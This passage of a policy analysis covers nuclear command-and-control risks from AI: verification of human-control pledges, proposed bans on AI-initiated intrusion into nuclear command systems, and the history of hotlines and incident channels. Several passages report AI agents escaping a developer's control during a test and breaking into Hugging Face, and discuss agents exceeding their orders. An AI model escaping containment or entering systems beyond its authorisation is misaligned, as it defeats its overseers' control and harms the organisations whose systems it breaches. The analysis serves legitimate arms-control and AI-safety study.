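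None of these checks would find a command system that a government had not declared. The IAEA had the same problem with nuclear facilities. Its original inspections covered declared facilities, and Baker knows of no country that diverted a significant quantity of material from one. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran built secret facilities instead, and inspectors missed them. The agency later gained broader rights to investigate suspicious sites in countries that agreed, but it still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies.

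Intelligence would matter even more in checking a human-control rule. Automatic launch systems need engineers to build them and officers to maintain them, and any of these people might reveal a violation. A violation could therefore be detected even without inspections, though nobody can say whether the chance reaches 20%. A right to inspect suspicious sites might add less than negotiators hoped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed such "challenge inspections" for decades and that no country has ever used them.

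Negotiators may have to leave some things unchecked, as they did in 1963. In talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests that year, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. A human-control treaty could provide for inspections of keys and launchers, and rely on declarations for the use of AI in warning and advice.

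### Detargeting and biological weapons

In January 1994, presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed, without any verification, that by the end of May their countries would no longer aim strategic missiles at each other. Russia reached similar understandings with Britain and China that year, and China and the United States did so in 1998. The United States set its land-based missiles to fall in the open ocean if launched by accident.

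Neither side could see the target data in the other's missiles, and crews could restore the wartime targets within minutes at most. Detargeting therefore offered no protection against a deliberate attack or a mistaken response to a false alarm, because in both cases someone would choose the targets before launch. It helped only if a missile launched without anyone ordering it. But both sides also had little reason to cheat, because they could re-aim their missiles so quickly that keeping them aimed in peacetime gained them almost nothing.

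The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it but secretly ran a huge weapons programme, partly behind the front of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and caused more than 60 deaths, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

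The Soviet leadership saw a large gain from violating the Biological Weapons Convention and a small risk of detection. Violations were easy to hide because equipment for making biological weapons also has civilian uses. Daley, drawing on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Later negotiations on inspections failed partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, and the convention still has no formal verification system.

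The difference in what each government could gain by cheating explains most of the contrast. The 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty fits the same pattern. It had no verification of its own, and American intelligence agencies doubted that they could confirm Russian compliance once START I's inspections ended. According to Baker, they expected Russia to comply anyway because a large arsenal was expensive to maintain.

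For most nuclear powers, a ban on letting machines decide to launch is closer to detargeting. They have no evident wish to let machines decide, and a secret automatic system would not deter an enemy who had never heard of it. But the Soviet Union did not advertise Perimeter, perhaps because its main use was to reassure its own leaders. A government that wanted such reassurance might gain from cheating secretly. It could also obey the ban for years and then switch on an automatic system in a crisis, just as crews could restore a missile's targets.

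Limits on AI in warning and advice look more like the ban on biological weapons. The forbidden software might bring a real advantage and would be hard to tell apart from permitted software that sorts the same data.

### Whether an uncheckable pledge is worth having

Lin would not rely on agreements of this kind. He argues that their benefits would have to outweigh the risk of giving up useful capabilities, which he thinks is unlikely without verification. That objection, like the fear that China would cheat, is a weak argument against a ban on letting machines decide to launch nuclear weapons, a use of AI that Lin himself calls absurd.

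Such a pledge could do some good even if rivals never believed it. Officers and engineers could cite it when a superior or a contractor proposed to remove a human step. Exposure would also be more damaging, because a leaked plan for automatic launch would be evidence of a broken promise as well as an embarrassment. The Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet programme, but it still forced Moscow to hide it and gave Washington and London a legal basis for demanding that Yeltsin shut it down.

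Acton and colleagues accept a similar uncertainty in their proposal that China and the United States declare their stocks of weapon-usable nuclear material. Nobody could fully verify those declarations, so each government would have to judge whether it was still better off having the information. A sensible test for commitments to human control is whether a government would regret its own restraint if it learned that its rival had been cheating. Washington would not regret having kept machines from making launch decisions, but it probably would regret having limited its early-warning software.

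## Rules against AI intrusion into nuclear command systems

A government could keep every promise about human control and still lose control of its nuclear weapons to an AI intrusion, meaning unauthorised entry or interference that AI carries out or steers. It could also wrongly believe this had happened. Nuclear powers could respond by promising not to attack or disturb each other's nuclear command systems. The effect of this non-interference rule would depend on whether it forbids only damage, only attacks that a machine starts, or any entry at all.

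### Why spying can look like an attack

An intruder has to find a weakness in a warning network, get in and learn how the network works, whether the aim is to copy data or shut the network down. Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, quote a veteran of such operations who said, "when you are in, you are in". Their study came out of a long dialogue between the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies.

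A government that finds malicious software in its command network needs time to work out what the software does, and the answer may not reassure it much. Acton (2020) points out in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that even if the software could only copy data, the intruder might use the same weakness to install something worse. The victim also knows that its defences failed and that at least some of its secrets are out, whereas a government rarely knows whether its camouflage has fooled a spy satellite. If those secrets include the locations of mobile missiles, the victim may fear that an attack on them is close.

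The intruder's purpose could be entirely defensive. In a crisis, each side badly wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch, and access to its networks might provide reassurance that no satellite could. A government could therefore break into those networks in the hope of avoiding a war, but its rival would take the intrusion for the start of one.

Dormant software in a warning system can also be dangerous. Klare (2019), in *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes?*, describes how leaders who believed an enemy had planted such software might stop trusting the system, and then assume the worst when it gave an ambiguous signal. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review included cyberattacks on nuclear command among the non-nuclear attacks that could justify a nuclear response. Under that policy, a president who mistook spying for an attack would have had a stated reason to consider using nuclear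 weapons.

Fear of intrusion can also weaken human control in peacetime. Acton warns that a government might remove the electronic locks on its weapons because a hacker could jam them shut. It might also pre-delegate launch authority to the many, mostly lower-level officers who can issue an order without electronic communications.

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a journal article, cites evidence on the other side. Studies of past incidents, conventional wars, war games and survey experiments all suggest that cyber operations do not make crises more violent and may sometimes calm them, perhaps because the damage is usually temporary and people react less emotionally to it than to bombs. These findings are a good reason not to assume that every intrusion will escalate. But there is no publicly known case of a nuclear power finding a rival inside its nuclear command system during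 a crisis, so the evidence comes mostly from less sensitive targets. According to the same article, attacks that exploit leaders' trust in their data are the most likely to escalate.

### Entanglement

Entanglement is the use of the same satellites, networks or sites for nuclear and conventional missions. Some American satellites provide warning and communications for both, and Perkovich and colleagues think China may already direct its nuclear and conventional missiles through one command system. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has missiles or aircraft that can carry either kind of weapon.

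In a conventional war, an attacker might try to disable the network that directs China's conventional missiles. If nuclear orders travel over the same network, Chinese leaders could conclude that the attack was meant to disarm them. The attacker might not know about the nuclear connection, because China would keep it secret. Malicious software can also spread by accident from a conventional network to a nuclear one, and physically isolating the nuclear network reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

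The obvious remedy is to separate nuclear command systems from other military systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a set of proposals from unofficial talks between American and Russian experts, recommends this where possible but says complete separation would be expensive. The Pentagon has been moving toward closer integration instead. According to Perkovich and colleagues, officials said a planned network linking sensors across all the armed services would be "intertwined" with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

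Separation can also help an attacker, which its supporters tend to miss. An attacker who knows which network carries the nuclear orders, and that they all pass through a few hubs, can be fairly confident of disabling it. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* concludes that such a network creates the strongest temptation to strike deliberately, while entangled networks make escalation by mistake more likely. The safest design, which keeps nuclear communications separate and gives them many small nodes and alternative routes, is also the most expensive and least efficient.

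### Intruders whom nobody sent

Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and whether a government ordered it. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible, but the culprits were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

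States can also plant false clues. Perkovich and colleagues describe how Russian hackers took over the tools of an Iranian group and used them against organisations in at least 35 countries. The attackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics made their software look North Korean, and investigators eventually traced that attack to Russia too. Investigators had time to correct the first impression in both cases, but a government in a nuclear crisis might not.

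AI adds the possibility of an intrusion that nobody ordered. In July 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's control during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to do well on the test. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own investigation on 26 August. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names staff of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, as the independent investigators.

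The incident shows that AI agents can break into another organisation's systems when no government has told them to. It did not touch nuclear systems, and it does not show that agents could enter one, since nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected anywhere. Russian specialists disagree about how safe that makes them. Three whom Acton quotes, including a former general in the missile forces, thought that isolation probably protects the command systems from cyberattack, while another called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats.

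An intrusion is harder to attribute when AI software could have carried it out without orders. Suppose China traced an intrusion into its warning network to an American company's computers. The trace could be correct even if the White House had known nothing about the intrusion. Chinese leaders would then have to decide whether to believe an American assurance that the software had acted by itself, since a government that had ordered the intrusion could give the same assurance.

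An agent working for a government could also exceed its orders. If an officer told it to map a conventional military network, it might follow a connection into a nuclear one without either of them realising. According to Jiang, even without a planned intrusion, one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

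### From the 1989 agreement to the 2026 proposals

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a limited non-interference rule before the internet was in wide use. Their top military officers signed the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series) in Moscow in June 1989, and it took effect in January 1990. The agreement defines interference with command and control networks as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the signals and systems a country uses to direct its forces. That wording is broad enough to include nuclear command, though the text doesn't mention it specifically.

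The agreement obliges each side to take measures to prevent such interference, but only under four conditions:

- It happens in peacetime.
- The armed forces of one side cause it.
- Those forces are operating close to the other side's forces.
- It could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment.

The rule suits a warship that jams the radio of another ship nearby. It would probably not apply to a hacker in an office on another continent, because the two countries' forces would not be near each other. It would also not apply to the civilian staff of an intelligence agency, or to anyone who copied data without disrupting the network. The definition of equipment leaves out spacecraft, so the rule would not cover damage to a warning satellite.

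The agreement's procedure is more useful than its scope. Forces that detect dangerous interference "may inform" the forces they suspect, which must quickly stop if they find they are the cause. The victim does not have to prove hostile intent, and the other side can stop without admitting any. Reporting is optional, whereas a 1971 agreement between the same two countries required them to report signs of interference with missile-warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war.

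In July 2014 Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, proposed that the United States, Russia and China agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems, as Marks (2014) reported in *CNAS: Make cyber deals with Russia, China*. He was concerned about deterrence, since a country that believed it had disabled its rival's nuclear systems might think it could attack without retaliation. Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* describes a similar proposal by Scott Malcomson of the New America think tank, who hoped that with real trust the three countries might even avoid the cost of modernising their nuclear defences. That saving is unlikely, because they would still have to protect their systems against attackers outside the agreement.

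Perkovich and colleagues went further in 2021 and examined a ban on any cyber intrusion into the core of nuclear command, including spying. They offered several ways to define the core:

- China and the United States could agree on a general description, such as command posts, early-warning satellites and radars, and the links between them.
- Each country could give the other a list of its own systems that are off limits.
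- Neither would provide a list, but a country that found an intruder in a core system would tell the suspected government, which would be expected to withdraw or give a reassuring explanation.

Any of these options could be limited to peacetime. The option without a list resembles the 1989 procedure but does not require the forces to be close together. Under both, a victim that reports an intruder reveals that it can detect one and loses the chance to watch the intruder or feed it false information.

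The Chinese participants generally liked these ideas and said such restraint would reduce the pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and keep it on higher alert. The Americans mostly thought the ideas unwise or impractical. They expected China to start any war, did not want to give up ways of limiting its missiles, and doubted that it would keep its word. Each side's view matched its interests, since the Chinese experts also doubted that their country could yet attack American systems as effectively.

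The American and Russian experts convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative were more willing to give up spying. They met between 2019 and 2021, but their recommendations came out in September 2023, during Russia's war in Ukraine. They wanted both countries to pledge publicly to stay out of each other's nuclear weapons, command and warning systems, in peacetime and in periods of tension. They also wanted neither country to help anyone else interfere with the nuclear systems of a state that complies with the NPT. They conceded that reliable verification might be impossible.

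In *Attacking the Brain*, Iore (2025) calls for a full treaty that would protect radars, networks and even key personnel, but accepts that distrust makes a binding agreement impossible for now.

The newest proposals are the first of these to deal directly with autonomous AI. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang published them in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to the Reuters story *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (AsiaOne, 2026), Sisson wants only humans to be authorized to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An AI system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang would forbid autonomous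 AI attacks on nuclear command systems, extend protection to energy, finance and healthcare, and set up a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### Three versions of the rule

Danzig would ban attacks, Sisson and Jiang would ban attacks that AI starts, and the Carnegie and Nuclear Threat Initiative proposals would ban all intrusion. The table shows how each of these three bans handles four problems that any such rule has to deal with.

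| Problem | No attack | No AI-initiated attack | No intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wish to spy | Spying stays legal | Spying stays legal | Governments must give it up |
| Wartime targeting | A peacetime rule costs planners little | Legal if a person orders it | Even a peacetime rule costs planners a lot |
| Deniable proxies | Covered only if the text makes governments answerable for them | Human hackers escape the rule | Covered only if the text makes governments answerable for them |
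| Weak attribution | The victim must identify the culprit and the purpose | The victim must also find out whether a person gave the order | The victim must identify only the culprit |

Governments might reject a ban on intrusion mainly because they want to keep spying on nuclear command systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's experts play down the loss of intelligence because information from inside these systems would probably not be decisive. Acton explains more convincingly why agencies want this access. Satellites in low orbit pass over a missile base only briefly, while an intruder in the right network can watch continuously. An agency with such access would be reluctant to give it up for a promise it could not verify.

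But most of the danger would remain if spying stayed legal. Under a ban on attacks alone, a victim that found an intruder would have to guess whether it was a permitted spy or a forbidden attacker. With a ban on any intrusion, the victim wouldn't need to guess the intruder's purpose to know that someone had broken the rule.

A ban on intrusions does not remove the need to guess an intruder's purpose when deciding how to respond. In a hypothetical example, a country finds 20 intrusions in its command systems over several years. Its rival was spying in 16 of them and preparing an attack in one, and outsiders or stray AI agents caused the other three. A leader who knew these proportions would see a 5% chance that any given intrusion was preparation for an attack. If a ban cut the rival's spying from 16 cases to one, only five intrusions would remain, but the chance that any one of them was preparation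 for an attack would rise to 20%.

The ban would achieve little if leaders became four times as likely to overreact to an intrusion that was not preparation for an attack. If the chance rose from 0.5% to 2%, the expected number of overreactions would fall only from 0.095 (19 intrusions × 0.005) to 0.08 (4 intrusions × 0.02). If the chance stayed at 0.5%, the expected number would fall to 0.02. A ban on spying is therefore much more valuable if a suspected government can quickly explain the intrusions that still occur.

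**Wartime targeting** is hard to restrict. Klare quotes the American defence experts James Miller and Richard Fontaine, who think both sides in a war between great powers would have "overwhelming incentives" to use cyber weapons early. Acton expects that an attack on nuclear command could at best delay a state's orders, since a determined state would find other ways to send them. Even a delay would help an attacker destroy missiles on the ground, so military planners will want to keep the option of such an attack.

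A peacetime ban on intrusion would leave a government with little ability to launch cyberattacks when a war began, because an attacker generally has to get into its rival's networks long before then. A peacetime ban on attacks alone would not have this effect. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* makes the point about missile systems, which an attacker would almost certainly have to penetrate in advance. Losing this wartime option is probably the strongest reason for American scepticism, and exempting wartime from the rule would not resolve it.

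The ban on AI-initiated attacks avoids the problem by permitting any attack that a person orders, which makes it the easiest rule to accept. By itself, though, it would let a government deliberately attack its rival's nuclear command, but a government whose AI agent got in by mistake and caused damage would violate it. The rule therefore works only as an addition to a ban on attacks.

The rule also needs careful wording, because a person could order an operation without foreseeing which systems an AI agent would enter. It should require a person to approve the specific target and the agent to stop if it reaches any other system. An agent can't always recognise a nuclear system whose owner has hidden it, so some risk would remain even if everyone complied.

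**Deniable proxies** divide the two sides in the opposite way from spying. Perkovich and colleagues suggest that governments should control allies they can influence and hackers who act under their direction, from their territory or with government-developed tools. American experts favoured this, but the Chinese doubted it was feasible in the political climate. A deal might cover both issues, with Washington accepting some limits on its own intrusions and Beijing accepting responsibility for intrusions from Chinese soil.

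The clause about territory matters most for AI agents. It would make the United States answerable if a company's test agents escaped and entered a Chinese command system, even if nobody in government had ordered it. It would also give Washington a reason to check how companies contain such agents. The clause about tools would be much harder to apply, because once a developer publishes an AI model for anyone to download, the developer's government cannot control who uses it.

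Weak attribution would make any of the rules less effective at deterring cheating. Acton argues that a ban on cyber operations against nuclear command could be enforceable, even though it is not verifiable in the usual sense, because the victim constantly searches its own networks and could respond in kind. Limits on a rival's launch software lack this advantage because no outsider can search for violations. But the victim has to identify the culprit as well as find the intrusion. If it finds half of all intrusions and correctly identifies the culprit in 40% of those, a violator has only a 20% chance of being caught. That is not quite enough to deter a government that would lose four times as much from exposure as it gained from cheating.

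Responding in kind would also mean breaking into the rival's nuclear command system, which the rule is supposed to prevent. If the victim had blamed the wrong country, it would start a second crisis with an innocent one. Sanctions or public exposure would be slower but safer.

Acton finds some encouragement in a 2015 agreement between presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. In 2018 an American counterintelligence agency judged that Chinese cyber activity had fallen and was aimed mostly at defence contractors and technology firms. Perkovich and colleagues report later allegations that China had stopped keeping the agreement faithfully. The case suggests that a promise can change behaviour for a while, though a state gives up less by forgoing commercial theft than by forgoing intelligence on an enemy's missiles.

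### A narrower place to start

A rule that protected everything connected to nuclear command would be easy to break by accident. The lists in these proposals extend to power supplies, parts suppliers and, in Iore's treaty, people. Each addition forbids more ordinary intelligence work and makes accidental violations more likely. A better first list would cover early-warning satellites and large radars. Rivals already know about most of them, so naming them reveals little, and false data from them could do the most harm.

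Perkovich and colleagues suggest that a rule for satellites could forbid false signals while still allowing jamming. A narrower rule could forbid only false signs of a missile attack. No government wants its rival to believe falsely that missiles are on the way, so governments could accept this ban even in wartime while giving up almost no military advantage. Hiding a real attack is more tempting. A government planning a first strike might want its enemy's warning systems to show no missiles, much as Stuxnet, a virus that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, showed Iranian operators normal readings while it wrecked their centrifuges.

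The best interim rule for other operations against nuclear command would probably limit who may approve them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's experts want only those who can order the use of nuclear weapons to have this authority, and Acton and the Carnegie study propose much the same. The change could matter in practice, since Klare reports that in 2018 the Trump administration gave military commanders advance approval for some offensive cyber operations. Adding Sisson's requirement would mean that no AI agent could start such an operation, and that a president who approved one would have to name its target. A rival could not verify compliance from outside, but a government would still have good reason to comply, because it would not want to learn of its own intrusion into Chinese or Russian nuclear command from the country that had discovered it.

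## How incident channels between nuclear rivals have worked

An incident channel is a standing link through which one government notifies or questions another about a dangerous event. A country that finds an intruder in its warning network, for example, needs a way to ask the suspected government about it. Washington and Moscow have had a channel since 1963 and later added several more, and other nuclear rivals followed. Some of these channels kept working through wars and broken treaties, but in other cases governments didn't use them when an accident happened, or called and got no answer.

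### The hotline

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 convinced both superpowers that their leaders needed a faster way to reach each other, and on 20 June 1963 they signed an agreement in Geneva to set up a direct link. The State Department's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes a pair of teletype terminals joined by a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government had to keep its end running continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The link carried text rather than speech, and *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) points out that this gave each side time to read a message carefully before responding.

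Neither leader is required to send a message in any situation. American negotiators thought it unnecessary, and perhaps unwise, to list in advance the situations that might call for one. They suggested only that the two sides reserve the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the hotline to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, which Moscow might have misunderstood. The two governments used it again during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. VOA's *Kremlin*, a fact-check by the American state broadcaster, also lists its use during the India-Pakistan war of 1971, the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Freeman and McFarland count dozens of uses in all.

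The State Department concludes that the hotline "has proved its worth", but the government is assessing its own system, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. The 1967 case is still fairly persuasive evidence that it helped, because ship movements are easy to misread and the Soviet navy could compare the American explanation with what the ships then did.

### The duty to report interference

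The 1971 accident agreement sets out when the United States and the Soviet Union must send each other a message. It came out of the same talks that produced the first limits on strategic weapons, and the U.S. Department of State provides the full text in *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a history of launch notifications by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), the Soviet Union had wanted joint action against attacks by third countries and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The United States preferred a set of notifications, and these make up most of the agreement.

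- Article 2 requires immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.
- Article 3 requires immediate notice if warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or "related communications facilities".
- Article 4 requires advance notice of missile launches that will leave national territory in the other country's direction.
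- Article 5 lets each government volunteer or request information about other unexplained nuclear incidents.

Governments send urgent messages mainly by the hotline. The duties in Articles 2 and 3 apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the government that detects the event has to judge whether it could.

Article 3 is the existing rule that comes closest to covering AI intrusion. It applies to interference by anyone, so a victim would not have to identify who was responsible before reporting it. A stray AI agent or a foreign intelligence agency that corrupted satellite data could trigger the duty to report. But the article covers only warning systems and related communications. It would not cover an intruder in the network that carries launch orders, unless that network shared equipment with the warning systems or their communications.

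The standard descriptions of the agreement give no example of an Article 3 notice. Perhaps nothing serious enough has happened, or the governments kept their messages secret. Governments may also be unwilling to reveal their weaknesses, as a notice can require. If Moscow had reported the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov handled in 1983, it would have told Washington that Soviet satellites could falsely indicate an attack. A victim of interference would also have to reveal a weakness immediately, possibly to the country exploiting it.

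### Incidents at Sea

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a navy that could operate far from home, and its ships began to harass American ones. They disrupted exercises, pushed against American ships and shone lights at the bridges to blind the crews. American ships did some of this too. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed off Norway while flying dangerously low over an American aircraft carrier. The Soviet Union formally asked for talks in 1971, and the two navies completed the Incidents at Sea agreement in less than seven months, signing it on 25 May 1972.

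Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists several acts that the agreement bans, including simulating attacks on the other side's ships and launching objects toward them. The agreement also provides signals for ships to use when they meet, and requires three to five days' warning to mariners and pilots of any action that may endanger them. The two navies report incidents directly to each other, and their delegations meet once a year to review the complaints.

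In 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days, after the landing ship USS Harlan County went to the Barents Sea to watch a Soviet anti-submarine exercise. The US Navy protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, but two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, which was due in Moscow on 12 May, less than five months after Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan.

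Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts how a Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, argued against delaying the review of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) accord. He argued that a delay might let the Soviets claim that Washington had breached the accord and reopen its terms, and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow and expressed their displeasure by declining the more lavish entertainment. Their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

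In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". He added that the US Navy had changed its own procedures after the Soviets complained about how American pilots approached their bombers. Lehman had an interest in calling the reviews a success, but his account is specific and includes an American concession. *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* (Bahney, Reiber and colleagues, 2021) also reports that troubling encounters at sea had become much rarer by the mid-1980s.

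Bahney and colleagues nevertheless argue against copying the agreement for cyber operations. Ships meet on the high seas, which no country owns, whereas hackers always operate on networks in some country's territory. Two hackers who run into each other are unlikely to do damage by accident, and they don't threaten each other by showing off their malware, as a bomber can by opening its bomb bay doors. The agreement also came out of a thaw in relations that has no equivalent today.

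These are good reasons to doubt that the rules for ships would work for AI, but weaker reasons to reject an annual review, which needs only two groups of professionals with complaints about each other. The claim about accidents is also less convincing now, because AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any government intending it.

### Launch notices

In November 1983 a group of American legislators proposed "crisis control centres" in Washington and Moscow. A more modest agreement followed in September 1987, creating two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers connected by a dedicated link for sending documents. Both governments now staff their centres around the clock, the Americans in the State Department and the Russians in the Ministry of Defence. Russia Matters notes that the two governments did not intend the centres to manage crises or replace the hotline.

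The centres' best-known job is to give notice of missile launches under an agreement of May 1988. Before either country launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, its centre must tell the other at least 24 hours ahead. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and where the warheads will land, and it remains valid for four days. When the receiving country's satellites then detect a missile's hot exhaust, its warning officers have reason to expect a test. A separate 1989 agreement requires 14 days' notice of one major heavy bomber exercise each year.

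Alberque and colleagues know of no disruption to the launch notices since 1988. Russia suspended its New START data exchanges in 2023 but said it was still sending launch notices. It also notified Washington in November 2024 before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, which suggests the system can work during a war.

The evidence is limited because both governments keep most information about compliance confidential. Alberque and colleagues infer that the exchange of launch notices continued after New START expired, partly from the fact that neither side had accused the other of stopping. In August 2026 the Russian Foreign Ministry said more directly that Russia gives the United States such notices on a reciprocal basis, the Russian state outlet RT reported. The ministry was rejecting an appeal by the United States and 40 other countries for all countries to give 24 hours' notice of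 launches. It called the proposal unrealistic and muddled and said it was meant for countries without such arrangements, according to the news site Lenta.ru.

Attempts to go further failed. In 2000 the two countries agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their early-warning systems day and night and report launches as they detected them, including those by other countries. The plan stalled over liability, taxes, money and American missile defences, and the two countries abandoned it after Russia violated the INF Treaty. Live data would have been far more useful in a false alarm than a notice sent the day before, but sharing it would have required each side to show the other what its sensors could see.

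### The cyber channel of 2013

In 2013 Washington and Moscow added cyber incidents to the work of the risk reduction centres. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three links, each for a different kind of official:

- The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data on malware that seemed to come from the other's territory.
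- The risk reduction centres would carry formal inquiries about cyber incidents "of national concern".
- A secure voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council if an incident became a crisis.

This division makes sense because an engineer could ask about a suspicious file without involving a president, and a president's adviser could call without waiting for an engineer's report. But after Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014, the United States suspended a related working group that was supposed to discuss threats and propose joint measures.

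The channel was still open on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American election, when President Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin that the United States would regard a cyberattack on the vote as a serious matter. An unnamed American official told NBC News that the message invoked international law, "including the law for armed conflict". VOA reports that it was the first time in his presidency that Obama had contacted Putin this way.

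Press accounts differ on which line carried the message. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius and the *New York Times* named the risk reduction centres' link, while NBC said it was the "Red Phone". These are probably two names for the same link, because NBC described an email system running through the same centres. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, described the line as an ordinary closed one that heads of state use for telephone conversations.

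Peskov's answer matters more than the mix-up over names, because Obama chose a crisis channel partly to show how serious he was, and the Kremlin then publicly denied that the channel was anything special. In 2013 the White House had said the centres were supposed to carry questions that might clear up a misunderstanding, but Obama sent a warning about conduct his government already blamed on Russia. The episode shows that the link could deliver a message quickly to top leaders, though it is poor evidence that either government would believe an innocent explanation sent over it.

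### A rocket and a missile

In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile launched from a submarine. Norway had notified Russia of the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar operators. The 1988 agreement did not apply to the launch because it covers only American and Russian ballistic missiles.

Norway sent its notice, and the failure happened inside the Russian government. A notice may have to pass through a foreign ministry, a defence ministry, a headquarters and a radar station, and any of them can lose it. If each of the four forwards 95% of notices, the radar operators will miss almost one in five (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%). The 95% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a risk reduction centre with its own staff and a fixed format is better than a diplomatic note. Even so, a centre in Moscow can only pass the message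 on, and the agreement sets no deadline for it to reach the radar operators.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. The two countries already had several incident channels. A hotline between their directors of military operations dates from about 1971. Since 2005 they have given each other at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, and in 2007 they signed an agreement on accidents related to nuclear weapons.

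India did not use its hotlines to tell Pakistan about the launch, and acknowledged it at a press conference 48 hours later, as Alberque and colleagues recount. The 2005 agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and its requirement of three days' notice could not be met for an accident, but India could still have telephoned. Some Pakistani leaders still maintain that India fired the missile on purpose, as a provocation or a test. An immediate call might not have persuaded them, but two days of silence made India's explanation harder to believe.

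### The calls Beijing refused

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a crisis line, but Wei declined the call. China's defence ministry explained several days later that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

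The line was the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had agreed on in 2008 after years of American requests. It is a procedure for arranging calls. One side asks for a conversation, and the other normally has 48 hours to respond, though senior officials are free to talk immediately. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, said that the Chinese answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. If a caller raised anything more sensitive, he said, the Chinese staff promised to check with their leaders, and then "nothing would happen".

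Before the refusal in 2023, Chinese officials had responded late or not at all to American calls in earlier crises. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, President Jiang Zemin would not take President Clinton's call for several days. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. In August 2022, neither Austin nor General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, could reach a counterpart during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

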